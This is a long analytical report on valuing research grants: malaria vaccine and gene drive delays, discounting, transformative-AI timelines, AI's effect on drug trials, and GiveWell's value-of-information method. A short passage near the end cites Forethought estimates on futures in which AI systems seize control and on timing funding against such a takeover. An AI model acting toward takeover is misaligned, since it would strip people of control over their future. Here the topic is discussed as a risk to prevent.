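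The pilots produced valuable evidence. allAfrica's *Five Years On, Africa Sees Results from Malaria Vaccine* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* which found that vaccinated children in the pilot countries, Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, were one-eighth less likely to die. WHO could perhaps have recommended the vaccine in 2015 and monitored its use, though this would have exposed more children to harm if the meningitis signal had been real. If full use prevented a tenth of the roughly 450,000 malaria deaths a year among children under five, each year of delay would mean 45,000 more deaths. The vaccine would have prevented far fewer deaths in the early years, because supply was short. Even in 2023, Works in Progress put the doses allocated for the following few years at only 18 million.

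The second vaccine, R21, reached approval faster. Katharine Collins co-invented it during her PhD, according to a Works in Progress podcast. It uses the same parasite protein as RTS,S with a different adjuvant, the ingredient that strengthens the immune response. PATH's *How the first malaria vaccine cleared the way for a second* explains that R21 could also reuse the trial infrastructure and clinical development plan built for RTS,S. So some of the money spent on RTS,S also shortened the delay for R21, a benefit that an estimate for RTS,S alone would have missed. In September 2023, Works in Progress predicted that WHO's approval of R21 was several years away, but WHO approved it the next month.

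More than six months after R21 was approved, one of the scientists behind it complained to Good Good Good, a news site, that millions of doses were sitting in a fridge in India. By contrast, several countries started using the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine within a week or so of its approval. Routine malaria vaccination began in 2024. allAfrica's *Gavi and Unicef Secure Lower Malaria Vaccine Price* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the vaccines were part of routine programmes in 25 African countries with more than 70% of the world's malaria. UNICEF had delivered more than 74 million doses, enough for at most 18.5 million children to get all four.

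Money and delivery are now the main obstacles to the rollout. The Center for Global Development estimated that the most ambitious version would exceed Gavi's malaria budget by $2–3 billion over five years. A deal announced in October 2026 will cut the price of RTS,S by about 40%, to €5.50 a dose, if a new factory passes WHO's checks. Getting children back for every dose is also difficult, according to ABC News' *The new malaria vaccine helps in Africa but faces dosing test* (2026). Nigeria was still extending vaccination slowly in November 2026, according to eNCA's *Jab by jab, house by house, Nigeria slowly rolls out malaria vaccine* (2026).

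### Gene drives and their receding date

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to far more of them, up to 99%. *Gene drive approaches for public health*, a 2026 policy brief from the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, describes two ways to use gene drives against malaria. The first is to spread a trait that makes mosquitoes less fertile or produces too few females, so that the population collapses. The second is to spread a trait that stops the parasite developing inside the mosquito, which leaves the population roughly as it was.

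Simulations of malaria in eight provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo indicate what a working gene drive might achieve. The modelled drive sits on the Y chromosome and destroys the X chromosome in a male's sperm, so he fathers almost only sons, which also carry the drive. The modellers simulated a single release of 300 of these mosquitoes in the middle of a 25-kilometre square. In the successful runs, malaria disappeared within seven years, and often within four. In several provinces, 80% coverage with both nets and drugs did not achieve this.

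Gene drives were the most cost-effective option overall if they destroyed at least 95% of X chromosomes and cost less than $7.17 per person per year in 2000 international dollars. That was the highest price the modellers tried, and they took their costs from earlier studies because nobody has deployed a gene drive. The simulations start on the day a working drive is released, so a funder can use them to estimate the yearly benefit but not the probability of success or the delay before release.

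Forecasts of the lag have lengthened considerably. In *The development of complex and controversial innovations*, Cisnetto and Barlow (2020) expected the work of Target Malaria, a research consortium founded in 2005 with core funding from the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, to end in a phased roll-out in the late 2020s. In spring 2025 Michael Santos, who directs GeneConvene, a programme that advises on such technologies, told the blogger Metacelsus that the first field trials were three to four years away and that researchers would probably apply for permission within two or three. A year later the Outreach Network expected nobody to propose a field trial until at least 2031. The Network supports this research, so it has little reason to exaggerate the wait. The application for a field trial, the earliest of these steps, is now expected later than the final roll-out was in the 2020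 forecast.

By 2025 no group had asked a regulator for permission, so regulators had not directly caused the delay. Santos attributed most of the delay to efficacy. A drive that makes females infertile gives a large advantage to any mosquito with a mutation that blocks it, so researchers have spent years on designs that make resistance less likely. An application also needs studies of allergic reactions, toxicity and genetic stability, and work with the communities around the trial site. Metacelsus concluded in 2023 that politics and regulation were the main obstacles. The two views overlap, because regulators' future requirements determine much of the laboratory work.

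As of late 2026, no gene drive had been released from containment. The closest step was in 2019, when Target Malaria released a small number of sterile male mosquitoes that carried no gene drive in Burkina Faso. Research institutes in Burkina Faso, Ghana and Mali are no longer partners in Target Malaria, and its contained studies are in Uganda. A separate programme, Transmission Zero, has shown in the laboratory in Tanzania that its modified mosquitoes can block the malaria parasite.

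When a project's expected date slips, a funder should assume a longer lag and usually a lower probability of success, because a project whose first trial is always five years away looks much like one that will never have a trial.

### Putting the lag into the estimate

The previous formula multiplied the probability of success by the yearly benefit and the speed-up. Delay adds one factor:

value = probability × yearly benefit × years of speed-up × ((1 − g) ÷ (1 + r))^L

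Here L is the lag in years, g is the fraction by which the problem shrinks each year without the grant, and r is the discount rate, the fraction by which the funder marks down a benefit for each year of delay. The value of g is a forecast, while r is partly a choice.

A hypothetical project costs $1.5 million and has a 10% chance of success. Its product would prevent 100,000 DALYs a year, and the grant would bring it forward by three years. With no lag, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 100,000 × 3 = 30,000 DALYs prevented, at $50 each. If the problem shrinks by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%, each year of waiting multiplies the value by 0.98 ÷ 1.04 = 0.942, which halves it about every 12 years. After 5 years, 74% of the value remains and preventing a DALY costs about $67. That cost rises to about $91 after 10 years and $164 after 20.

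Since g and r are small, only their sum matters much. A funder who is unsure whether malaria will decline by 2% a year or not at all faces the same uncertainty as one who can't choose between discount rates of 4% and 2%. On Metacelsus's figures, malaria deaths fell from nearly 900,000 a year to about 600,000 over 25 years, which makes g about 1.6%. Progress has recently stalled, and if g is now zero, the 20-year cost in the example falls from $164 to $110.

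The formula also treats all three years of speed-up as if they came at once, in year L. Counting them one after another lowers the value by about 6%. For a seven-year speed-up, the reduction is 16%, which is large enough to include in the calculation.

Uncertainty about the lag, by contrast, lowers the estimated cost per DALY. Suppose the lag is equally likely to be 5 or 35 years. Using the average of 20 years would give $164 per DALY. But 74% of the value survives a 5-year wait and 12% survives a 35-year wait, an average of 43%, so the correct cost is about $115. Most of the expected value comes from the shorter lag. A funder should therefore run the formula for a range of lags and average the resulting benefits, using a separate speed-up for each lag because the two are probably correlated.

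### Should a later year of health count for less?

Health agencies use different values of r. NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to buy, discounts both costs and health gains at 3.5% a year. The Global Burden of Disease study, which produces the most widely used DALY figures, discounted at 3% in its early editions and stopped with the 2010 edition. The simulations of gene drives in the Congo did not discount either. The table shows how these differences affect the example. Its last column gives the highest r at which a DALY would still cost no more than $100, Coefficient Giving's current bar.

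| Lag | r = 0 | r = 1.5% | r = 3% | r = 4% | Highest r that meets $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $55 | $60 | $64 | $67 | 12.6% |
| 10 years | $61 | $71 | $82 | $91 | 5.0% |
| 20 years | $75 | $101 | $135 | $164 | 1.5% |

Some of the usual reasons for discounting do not apply to health. People will probably be richer in 2046, so an extra dollar will do them less good, and a funder should discount income gains accordingly. But an extra year of healthy life will be worth no less to the person who lives it. Impatience is a poor reason to discount when the people who wait are not the people who decide. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey called discounting on that ground ethically indefensible. The risk that a war or a collapsing health service will prevent the benefit is a good reason to discount, but only if the estimated probability of success does not already include it. The chance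 that AI overtakes the project should also be counted only once, and the next section gives it its own factor.

The best argument for a positive discount rate on health is that funders can invest their money and spend it later. Suppose a funder can always buy a healthy year for $100 and can earn 4% a year on its investments. Today $1 million buys 10,000 healthy years. Invested for 20 years, it grows to $2.19 million and buys 21,900. A funder who doesn't discount health should therefore wait, and in 20 years it should wait again for the same reason, so it never helps anyone. Health economists call this the postponement paradox, and many conclude that health and money must have the same discount rate.

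The paradox depends on the price staying at $100. If the cheapest opportunities run out and the price of a healthy year rises by 3% a year, money invested at 4% buys only about 1% more health each year, so the consistent discount rate is about 1% (1.04 ÷ 1.03 − 1 = 0.0097). A funder can derive r from forecasts of its investment return and of the growth in the price of a healthy year, without first settling the ethics. The second forecast is difficult, since Coefficient Giving's price for a healthy year doubled in a day when it lowered its bar.

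Morris and colleagues cite a calculation that doesn't require choosing a discount rate in advance. For British research on heart disease, the health gains alone gave a return of 13% a year with a lag of 10 years, 9% with a lag of 17 and 6% with a lag of 25. The return is the discount rate at which the benefits equal the cost, so with a 25-year lag the research was worth paying for to anyone whose discount rate was below 6%. The last column of the table works in the same way.

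A funder has to use the same discount rate for research and for the alternative. At 4%, a child's death that costs 60 years of healthy life counts as about 23 DALYs, so discounting also lowers the value of bed nets. If the research would save children too, this reduction cancels out, and discounting affects the comparison only through the lag. If the research would instead spare adults an illness lasting a few years, discounting within the DALY reduces its value much less, so it compares better with nets than the lag alone would suggest.

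With a lag of 5 years, raising the discount rate r from zero to 4% increases the cost per DALY by about a fifth, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the speed-up. At 18 years, the lag for atorvastatin, a 4% rate halves the value and lowers the corrected SROI from 5,700x to about 2,800x, still above the bar at the time. At 20 years, a 4% rate more than doubles the cost in the example, from $75 to $164, and a rate of only 1.5% is enough to make the project miss the bar. No field trial of gene drives is expected before 2031, and wide use would come some years later, so the choice of r could decide whether the grant is made.

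## What changes if AI may transform the world before the research pays off

The delay formula discounts a late benefit because the problem may shrink and because money can earn a return elsewhere. Transformative AI is a further reason to discount it. If AI produces a cure for tuberculosis in 2038, a grant that would have brought atorvastatin into wide use against the disease in the 2040s will have helped nobody. The grant would also help nobody if an AI catastrophe left no clinics to prescribe the drug. A funder can cover both cases with one number, h, the annual chance that the world changes so much that the result no longer matters.

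### The yearly chance and the forecasts behind it

If h stays constant, the chance that a result still matters after L years is (1 − h)^L, and the funder multiplies the project's value by that chance. Over ten years, a project keeps 60% of its value at h = 5% and 35% at h = 10%. Over 18 years, the lag for atorvastatin, it keeps 40% and 15%. The corrected SROI of 5,700x then falls to about 2,300x at h = 5% or 860x at h = 10%, compared with a current bar of 1,000x. If the funder also discounts at 4% a year, the SROI before this adjustment is 2,800x, and it falls to about 1,100x or 420x.

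Forecasters usually give a median date, the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. If that date is n years away, a constant annual probability h must satisfy (1 − h)^n = ½. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 post about transformative AI (TAI), made this conversion for two forecasts. AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median of 2040 gave 3.8% a year, and the median of 2059 from a survey of 738 experts by the research group AI Impacts gave 1.9%.

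Both forecasts date from August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. More recent forecasts have shorter timelines and are vaguer. In *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), researchers at Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, guess that the world's capacity for research on AI strategy will be 100 times today's in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. That would probably happen before AI had changed hospitals or farms, so 2031 is an early date for a health funder's purposes. Coefficient Giving wrote in July 2026 that shorter estimated timelines were one reason to spend its global health money faster, since a much richer world would need less of it later. It gave no dates and said that Berger and Reid have different timelines.

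The table shows what several medians imply for a grant made in 2026.

| Median date | Yearly chance h | Value kept, 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 18-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 12.9% | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| 2035 | 7.4% | 68% | 46% | 25% |
| 2040 | 4.8% | 78% | 61% | 41% |
| 2059 | 2.1% | 90% | 81% | 69% |

A constant h is a simplification, because most forecasters think a transformation is unlikely next year and more likely later. Suppose the transformation is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years, so the median date is ten years away. A project with a five-year lag then keeps 75% of its value, compared with 71% under a constant h with the same median. A project with a 20-year lag keeps none of its value, compared with 25% under the constant h.

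A funder who cannot choose between forecasts of when AI will transform the world should average the share of value the project keeps under each, as with uncertain lags. If medians of 2031 and 2059 seem equally plausible, an 18-year project keeps 38% of its value. Averaging the two yearly chances of transformation instead would give 25%. Nearly nine-tenths of the 38% comes from the later forecast, so the funder should plan the project for a world that changes slowly, even if it thinks faster change is just as likely.

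The same factor applies to the alternative use of the money, though usually with less force. A bed net prevents a child's death within about two years, which leaves little time for AI to make the net useless. The child then lives for decades, and AI could lengthen that life as well as end it. Commenters on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that, for programmes that save lives, a funder should discount only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe. They added that AI's benefits might take years to reach the poorest countries, so the date AI arrives might be too early a cut-off.

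Raising the discount rate reduces the estimated value of a programme more when its benefits take longer to arrive. In 2022 GiveWell used a rate of 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points to account for major changes in the world. According to the same post, a rate of 5% would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by 19%, and a rate of 7% would cut it by about 45%. Most of deworming's estimated benefit is higher earnings in adulthood, many years after the child takes the pills.

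### Cook's model of fast and slow spending

In 2022 Tristan Cook built a model of how a funder should divide its budget, year by year, when artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) may arrive at an uncertain date. Cook's "fast" interventions, such as pain relief, help immediately but have no lasting benefit. The "slow" ones, such as schooling or an animal welfare law, help in their first year and for many years after. Research is slower still, because it does no good in its first years.

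The model has four parts:

- **Money.** The fund grows at a fixed interest rate and shrinks by whatever the funder spends on either kind of intervention.
- **Slow benefits.** Spending on slow interventions adds to a stock of benefits, with each extra dollar adding less than the last. A fixed share of the stock wears off every year.
- **Total good.** Each year's good is the benefit of that year's fast spending plus the whole stock of slow benefits. The model multiplies this by the chance that AGI has not yet arrived and by a further discount for other risks.
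- **Warning.** With some probability the funder learns a year ahead that AGI is coming, and puts all its remaining money into fast interventions.

A computer then searches for the spending plan with the largest total. In Cook's first run, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. The best fast intervention does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much over the long run. Capital grows at 5%, the further discount is 3%, and the chance of a warning is 50%. The second run changes only the AGI probabilities, to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, and its best plan spends more on fast interventions.

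In both runs, the slow intervention still does more good with the first dollar. If it does 1 unit of good in its first year and the effect declines by 5% a year, it does the 20 units in total that Cook's ratios imply. After the 3% discount, the first run's AGI dates (h of about 3.8% a year) reduce that total to about 8.8 units, and the second run's dates (about 8.3% a year) reduce it to 6.5. The fast intervention does 5 units, so it would do more good with the first dollar only if h rose above about 13%. The funder in the model therefore spends on fast interventions partly because of diminishing returns, having already bought the best slow opportunities. Cook gives this explanation for the first run.

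Cook offered the model as an illustration and warned that its results are sensitive to the inputs. The model compresses the forecast into a finite period, which creates an artificial jump at the end, and it assumes that opportunities to do good stay the same over time. Cook also acknowledges that the further discount is crude.

### The dispute over slow work for animals

Much of the money for farmed animals goes to campaigns that get companies to promise better conditions, such as cage-free housing for hens. In 2025 and 2026 animal advocates argued over what such promises are worth if AI transforms the economy. Proponents of heavy discounting argued that a promise lasts only as long as the company, the farm and the market for eggs. Nobody can say whether McDonald's would still exist, or honour its pledge, in an economy that no longer needed human labour. They advised funders to count only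 the benefits that come before the transformation unless there was a specific reason to expect a longer effect. As a rough method they suggested a 10% yearly discount or, more simply, ignoring any benefit more than ten years away.

These two rules can give quite different results. With a 10% yearly discount, about 35% of the value of a permanent benefit comes after year ten, and the simpler rule counts none of it. The proponents also adjusted an estimate of cage-free campaigns in Poland, which had assumed that pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. They reduced this to nine years, which in this report's terms raises h from 1.9% to 7.4%. They spent only two or three days on the question and described their work as shallow.

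One critic described six outcomes for 2050, ranging from a world without physical humans to one without AGI, and thought a cage-free pledge would survive in three of them. In one of the three, people still want cheap, familiar food after radical change, and McDonald's has no reason to drop its policy. If all six outcomes are equally likely, the pledge has a 50% chance of lasting 25 years, so h is about 2.7% a year. The proponents answered that even the normal-looking futures would probably be stranger than the critic imagined. The two sides' estimates of h differ by about five percentage points a year, and no existing evidence can settle that disagreement.

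A survey in 2025 took the short timeline as given and looked at how soon each kind of work could help an animal.

| Work | Time until animals benefit | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stunning machines for shrimp, fish or chickens | Almost none | An existing boat or plant installs them |
| Lower demand for beef | 18–22 months | The cattle are already alive |
| Cage-free eggs | Months to years | Farmers must rebuild or convert barns |
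| Slower-growing chicken breeds | One year to several | Breeders must first raise several generations of parent birds |
| Cultivated meat | Probably too long to matter | Nobody makes it on an industrial scale |

When time is short, delaying tactics can rank higher because longer-lasting alternatives lose value. Some advocates concluded that the delaying tactics themselves gain value, but a five-year delay to a farm that takes five years to build prevents the same five years of farming, years six to ten, whether farming ends in ten years or twenty. The ranking can still change. For example, a measure that spares four animals a year permanently beats one that spares five a year for ten years if farming lasts twenty years (80 animals against 50), but loses if farming lasts ten (40 against 50).

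A 2026 reply argued that transformative AI might not be decisive. Few people, it argued, put the chance that the world stays much the same for ten years below 10%, so a slow intervention worth more than five times a fast one should still be the better choice. That threshold is right if the fast option takes three years to work, but too low if it works sooner. A 10% chance of lasting ten years means an h of about 21%, and at that rate an option loses half its value in three years. A slow option that takes ten years keeps 10% of its value, so it must be five times as good as the three-year option. It must be about eight times as good as a stunning machine that works within a year, and ten times as good as an option that works immediately.

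The threshold falls quickly with less extreme forecasts. With a median forecast of 2031, a one-year option becomes about 3.5 times as attractive relative to a ten-year option. This agrees with the guess in the reply that AI shifts the comparison by a factor of three or four. Very few estimates in this field are accurate to within a factor of four, so AI will reverse many close comparisons but not lopsided ones.

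The reply's better argument is that long bets are fragile even without AI. A plan that takes 15 years may need continued funding, stable politics, working democratic institutions, willing regulators and a continuing human influence on wild places. If each of these five conditions has a 97% chance of holding in any year, the chance that all of them hold for 15 years is 0.97^75, or about 10%. Adding an AI risk of 5% a year lowers it to about 5%. The AI risk roughly halves the plan's expected value, but the other risks had already reduced it by about 90%. These figures are illustrative, and they overstate the problem if the conditions tend to fail together or if a project can recover from a bad year.

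### Research that AI could finish

So far the calculation has assumed that an unfinished project is worth nothing once AI takes over the research. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, disputed this for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Nesov argued that future AI systems could continue research that people had only begun, and do it better if people had already worked out which questions mattered. Partial progress on theory that would take humans decades to finish could then be useful within a few years.

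If S is the chance that the world has not changed by the time the project would pay off, and s is the share of its value that survives a handover to AI, the project keeps S + s(1 − S) of its value. If the median forecast for the change is 2035 and the project takes 18 years to pay off, S is 25%. The project then keeps about 33% of its value if s is 10%, and about 63% if s is 50%. For long projects, s therefore matters as much as the date of the change.

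A critic who replied to Nesov thought short timelines would cut the usefulness of such research by about a factor of ten. The critic argued that every hour spent on distant theory is taken from work on existing systems, and that a mistaken research programme could send future AI researchers in the wrong direction. Another commenter pointed out that someone has to choose to run the AI on the problem, so a line of research that AI companies don't respect may go nowhere. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, which is based on about a week's work, forecasts that AI will make most research on AI capabilities ten times faster before it does the same for safety research. In that case, the world might change before the handover could happen.

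*Which questions can't we punt?* draws the opposite lesson from the same prospect. It argues that if AI will later do far more work on a question than people can do now, people should leave it alone and work on whatever they must decide before then. A commenter estimated that a 50% chance of AI later doing more than 100 times as much work on a topic roughly halves the value of working on it now, and that a 90% chance cuts the value tenfold. The commenter thought a 90% chance was hard to justify, while one of the Forethought researchers thought it was often reasonable. Because some topics are many times more valuable than others, halving a topic's value will often leave the ranking unchanged, but a tenfold cut rarely will.

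s is probably highest for data that take years to collect. One reply to Nesov gave the example of ageing research, which requires following people for decades. AI might analyse such records in an afternoon, but it cannot go back and collect them. This favours long-running measurement over long-running theory, whereas Nesov emphasised theory.

Even a correct h measures only how likely each future is, and a funder also needs to know how much its money could do in each one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its two estimators judged that a future in which AI systems don't seize control would be worth more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, by 29% and 54% respectively. For someone working to prevent such a takeover, focusing on 2027 then makes sense only if they could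 reduce the risk by that much more there. Forethought thinks this may be true of experienced researchers who can start today. It thinks it is not true of most funders, because nobody can train researchers and build organisations quickly enough to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, so it advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. The estimators warn that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day, so this advice depends more on how long it takes to train researchers and build organisations than on their estimates.

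### Does AI shorten the lag?

AI could also make research more valuable by bringing its results sooner. Preclinical drug work, which is everything done in laboratories and animals before the first human trial, has already become faster. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports a survey by the investment bank TD Cowen in which 80 industry leaders and insiders put the savings in preclinical time and cost at up to 70%.

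Human trials have not become faster. The median time from first human trial to approval was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade magazine. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts it at 10 years in 2025. Trials took longer to enrol patients and to run, and companies left longer gaps between them. The AI-enabled programmes that did so well in Phase 1 passed Phase 2 no more often than others, and too few had reached Phase 3 to compare.

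Slow trials and adoption limit the gain from faster preclinical work. Suppose a drug needs 5 years of preclinical work, 10 years of trials and 10 years to reach wide use. Cutting the preclinical stage by 70% reduces the lag from 25 years to 21.5, or 14%. At h = 5%, that raises the value kept from 28% to 33%. Eliminating the preclinical stage would still leave a lag of 20 years. Atorvastatin gains nothing from faster preclinical work, because it is already in human trials.

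Better drugs would not necessarily bring faster trials. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its duration. In osteoporosis, her example, rat studies predict the effects of drugs so well that 83.7% of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development, because the trials are still too slow and expensive to attract much investment. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

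The strongest objection to Teslo is that if AI were nearly certain a drug would work, the drug might need a much smaller trial, or none. She answers that AI would need large amounts of human data to be that certain, and those data come from trials. Regulators could also shorten the process by accepting early biological markers instead of waiting for fractures. Australia lets most early trials start once an ethics committee approves them, without separate permission from the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that sites there begin dosing patients about twice as fast as sites in the United States. AI can help with paperwork, choosing sites and finding patients, and *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes Formation Bio, a company trying to use it to speed up trials.

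In *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals worth $10–30 million, Coefficient Giving expects AI to speed up literature reviews and molecular design far more than hands-on laboratory work, trials, regulatory review and manufacturing. It invites projects that prepare the slower stages, including trial sites and regulators in poorer countries. Trial sites take years to build, and each extra one becomes more valuable if AI produces many more candidate drugs.

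Fieldwork has similar limits. In 2025, Wild Animal Initiative expected AI to speed up modelling and video analysis long before it could collect blood from wild animals or test whether a proposed measure of welfare works. A study that follows animals through three breeding seasons would still take three years, even with faster analysis.

Research that consists of argument and computation has no such stage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once AI matches human researchers, the total research effort of AI systems would grow about fivefold a year for a decade under conservative assumptions, and about 25-fold a year under aggressive ones. A grant made today for such work could lose much of its value within a year or two of AI matching human researchers.

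### When to wait for cheaper research

AI also speeds up whoever would have produced the result without the grant. Suppose a laboratory stage takes five years with today's tools, and another team would have started it three years from now. If the tools available by then cut the time needed by 70%, the other team finishes 4.5 years from now, half a year before a grantee who started today and never changed methods. A grantee who switches to the new tools after three years does the remaining two years of work in 0.6 years and finishes after 3.6. The grant then speeds up the result by 0.9 years, less than a third of the three years a funder would have assumed without accounting for AI.

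Physicists have worked out when it is better to delay a large calculation and buy a faster computer later. If the job would take τ years today and computers become faster by a factor of e (about 2.72) every c years, starting it after t years means finishing t + τe^(−t/c) years from now. Waiting gets the job done sooner only if τ is greater than c, and the best wait is then c × ln(τ/c) years. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* derives this threshold for computers that double in speed every 18 months, and *Simulations* (2012) gives the corresponding c as 2.17 years. A calculation that would take ten years today finishes soonest, in 5.5 years, if it starts after 3.3 years.

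*You should delay engineering heavy research* applies the idea to AI safety research. It suggests assuming that coding time halves every year, which makes c about 1.4 years, and asking why each project shouldn't wait two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time. By that standard, it judges about half of its author's 2024 papers mistimed. Some work shouldn't wait, such as reporting a security flaw, removing an obstacle for other researchers, or informing a current policy debate.

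The physicists' rule minimises time, but a funder also cares about cost. Suppose a project costs $1 million, and 60% of that is for software work that will cost half as much next year. Waiting a year saves $300,000 but loses the first year of the speed-up. If the speed-up was five years, with a 4% discount rate and h = 5%, that first year is worth 24% of the speed-up's total value. If the project does as much good as $2 million spent at the funder's bar, waiting loses about $480,000 of value, so the funder should pay now. If it only just meets the bar, waiting loses about $240,000, so the funder should wait.

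For a clinical trial in which software is 10% of the cost, waiting saves only $50,000 per $1 million, so even a project that only just meets the bar should start now. Waiting is also less useful when a project can adopt new tools as they appear. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, finds that faster expected progress favours waiting mainly when a company would be stuck with the system it first installed. A research grant that fixes its methods and staff for five years is similarly stuck. A grant that pays for patient recruitment now and leaves the analysis until the data are in avoids most of the loss from starting early.

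## The value of information from a study

Some research yields no new product. A trial of how much reading glasses raise poor workers' living standards, for example, would help few people outside the trial unless it changed what a funder pays for. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from making later decisions with better knowledge. GiveWell estimates this value before paying for a trial and publishes some of its spreadsheets, so outsiders can check the arithmetic.

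### When a study is worth nothing

Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on one of two programmes. The funder knows that programme A does 10 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's benchmark (10x). Programme B is equally likely to be 6x or 12x. B averages 9x, so without further study the funder chooses A. If a study revealed B's true value, the funder would switch to B half the time and get 12x, and otherwise stay with A, for an average of 11x, which is 1x more than without the study. The funder could therefore spend up to one-eleventh of its budget, about $900,000, on the study and do no worse on average.

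This gain is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the upper limit on what any study of the question can be worth. If X₁ to Xₙ are the true values of the options and E means the average over what the funder thinks possible, then:

EVPI = E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] − max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ])

The funder estimates the average payoff if it learned the true value of every option before choosing, then subtracts the average payoff of choosing the option that looks best today.

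A real study is worth less than the limit because it can be wrong. If a study of B gives the right answer 80% of the time, B averages 10.8x after a good result, and the study adds only 0.4x per dollar. If the study is right only two-thirds of the time, B averages 10x after a good result, so switching to B gains nothing and the study adds no value.

Now suppose B is equally likely to be 1x or 9x. Neither value beats A, so the funder will choose A whatever the study finds. The study has no decision value, even if it is free and the funder is very unsure about B.

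A study can also be worth paying for if it might show that the funder's preferred option is the worse one. If A is 10x and B is equally likely to be 9x or 13x, B averages 11x and the funder prefers it. A perfect study would have a 50% chance of showing that B is worse than A, in which case the funder would choose A instead. This raises the average to 11.5x.

### A $2 million trial

Brown, in *How does research affect philanthropy?*, sets out GiveWell's method with an example. Dan Brown, a program officer there, supposes that a trial costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of a positive result. After a positive result, GiveWell would move $10 million a year for ten years from programmes at 10x to the tested programme, which it would then rate at 11x. After any other result, nothing would change. In symbols:

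value of the trial = p × M × (c₁ − c₀) × A ÷ C

Here p is the chance of a result that moves money, M is the amount moved each year, c₁ and c₀ are the cost-effectiveness of the new and old uses, and C is the cost of the trial. A is the sum of the discount factors for the ten years, which is 8.11 at 4% a year. Moving $10 million from 10x to 11x does as much extra good as spending $10 million at the benchmark. The value is therefore 0.3 × $10 million × 1 × 8.11 = $24.3 million at the benchmark. Divided by the $2 million cost, that is about 12x.

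The trial is slightly more cost-effective than spending the $2 million on a 10x programme, but small changes to the inputs would reverse this result.

| Change to the example | Value of the trial |
|---|---|
| None | 12.2x |
| 20% chance of a positive result | 8.1x |
| Answer arrives ten years later | 8.2x |
| Both of these | 5.5x |
| Result affects five years of funding instead of ten | 6.7x |
| Tested programme turns out to be 10.5x | 6.1x |
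| Tested programme turns out to be 13x | 36.5x |
| 5% yearly chance that AI makes the question irrelevant | 9.4x |

The trial beats the 10x alternative only if the chance of a positive result is at least 25% or the answer comes no more than five years late. The example leaves out the trial's duration, because its ten years of better spending begin immediately. If the results take four years, the value is 10.4x.

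The difference between 11x and 10x matters as much as the probability, and it is harder to estimate. GiveWell's estimates can be wrong by much more than a tenth. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), program director Alex Cohen called them pretty noisy and cited one that was off by a factor of two. If estimates move that much, a programme that does well in a trial might end up far above 11x, and the 11x example would understate the trial's value.

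A study's value depends on how many years the funder will use its answer, because the funder pays for the study only once. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* compares this to choosing a coffee shop. Tasting the coffee at all five shops near the office makes sense for someone who will buy a cup every day for a year, but not for a visitor staying one weekend.

### The eyeglasses trial

GiveWell applied the method to a trial in May 2024. Hundreds of millions of people have trouble seeing close up because they have no reading glasses. Two earlier trials suggested that giving glasses to workers was about 15x in rural Bangladesh and about 11x for tea pickers in India. But one trial relied on workers' own reports of their income, and the other measured productivity instead of income. GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile range for the effect on income was 0% to 14%, which put the programme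 between 2x and 41x.

GiveWell's *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine — RCT of Eyeglass Provision* (2024) describes the new trial, in which researchers planned to enrol about 10,000 adults aged 35 to 65 in each of India and Kenya and randomly assign them to get glasses immediately or two years later. They will measure household consumption and vision-related quality of life after one and two years. The trial is large enough to detect a 3% rise in consumption, roughly what the programme needed to meet GiveWell's bar in Bangladesh. It costs $4.8 million, of which GiveWell pays $3.8 million.

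GiveWell ran the calculation for three possible future funding bars (8x, 10x and 12x) and took a weighted average. With a 10x bar, it estimated a 70% chance of funding glasses without the trial. That funding would be $34.4 million a year, so the expected amount was $24.1 million a year. It also estimated a 5% chance that the trial would fail and, if the trial succeeded, a 70% chance that it would show the programme was above the bar.

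| | Trial moves money to glasses | Trial moves money away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 20% |
| Money moved per year | $10.3 million | $24.1 million |
| Gain per dollar moved | 1x | 1x |
| Ten-year value, in dollars at the benchmark | $16.7 million | $39.0 million |

In the remaining 60% of cases, the trial changes nothing. Dividing the total of $55.7 million by $3.8 million gives about 15x, and the average over the three bars is about 14x. GiveWell then subtracted 20% for the risk of learning the wrong lesson from the trial and 10% for the chance that somebody else would have paid for it, and added 20% for the trial's influence on other funders. The result was 13x. About 70% of the value comes from the chance of taking money away from glasses.

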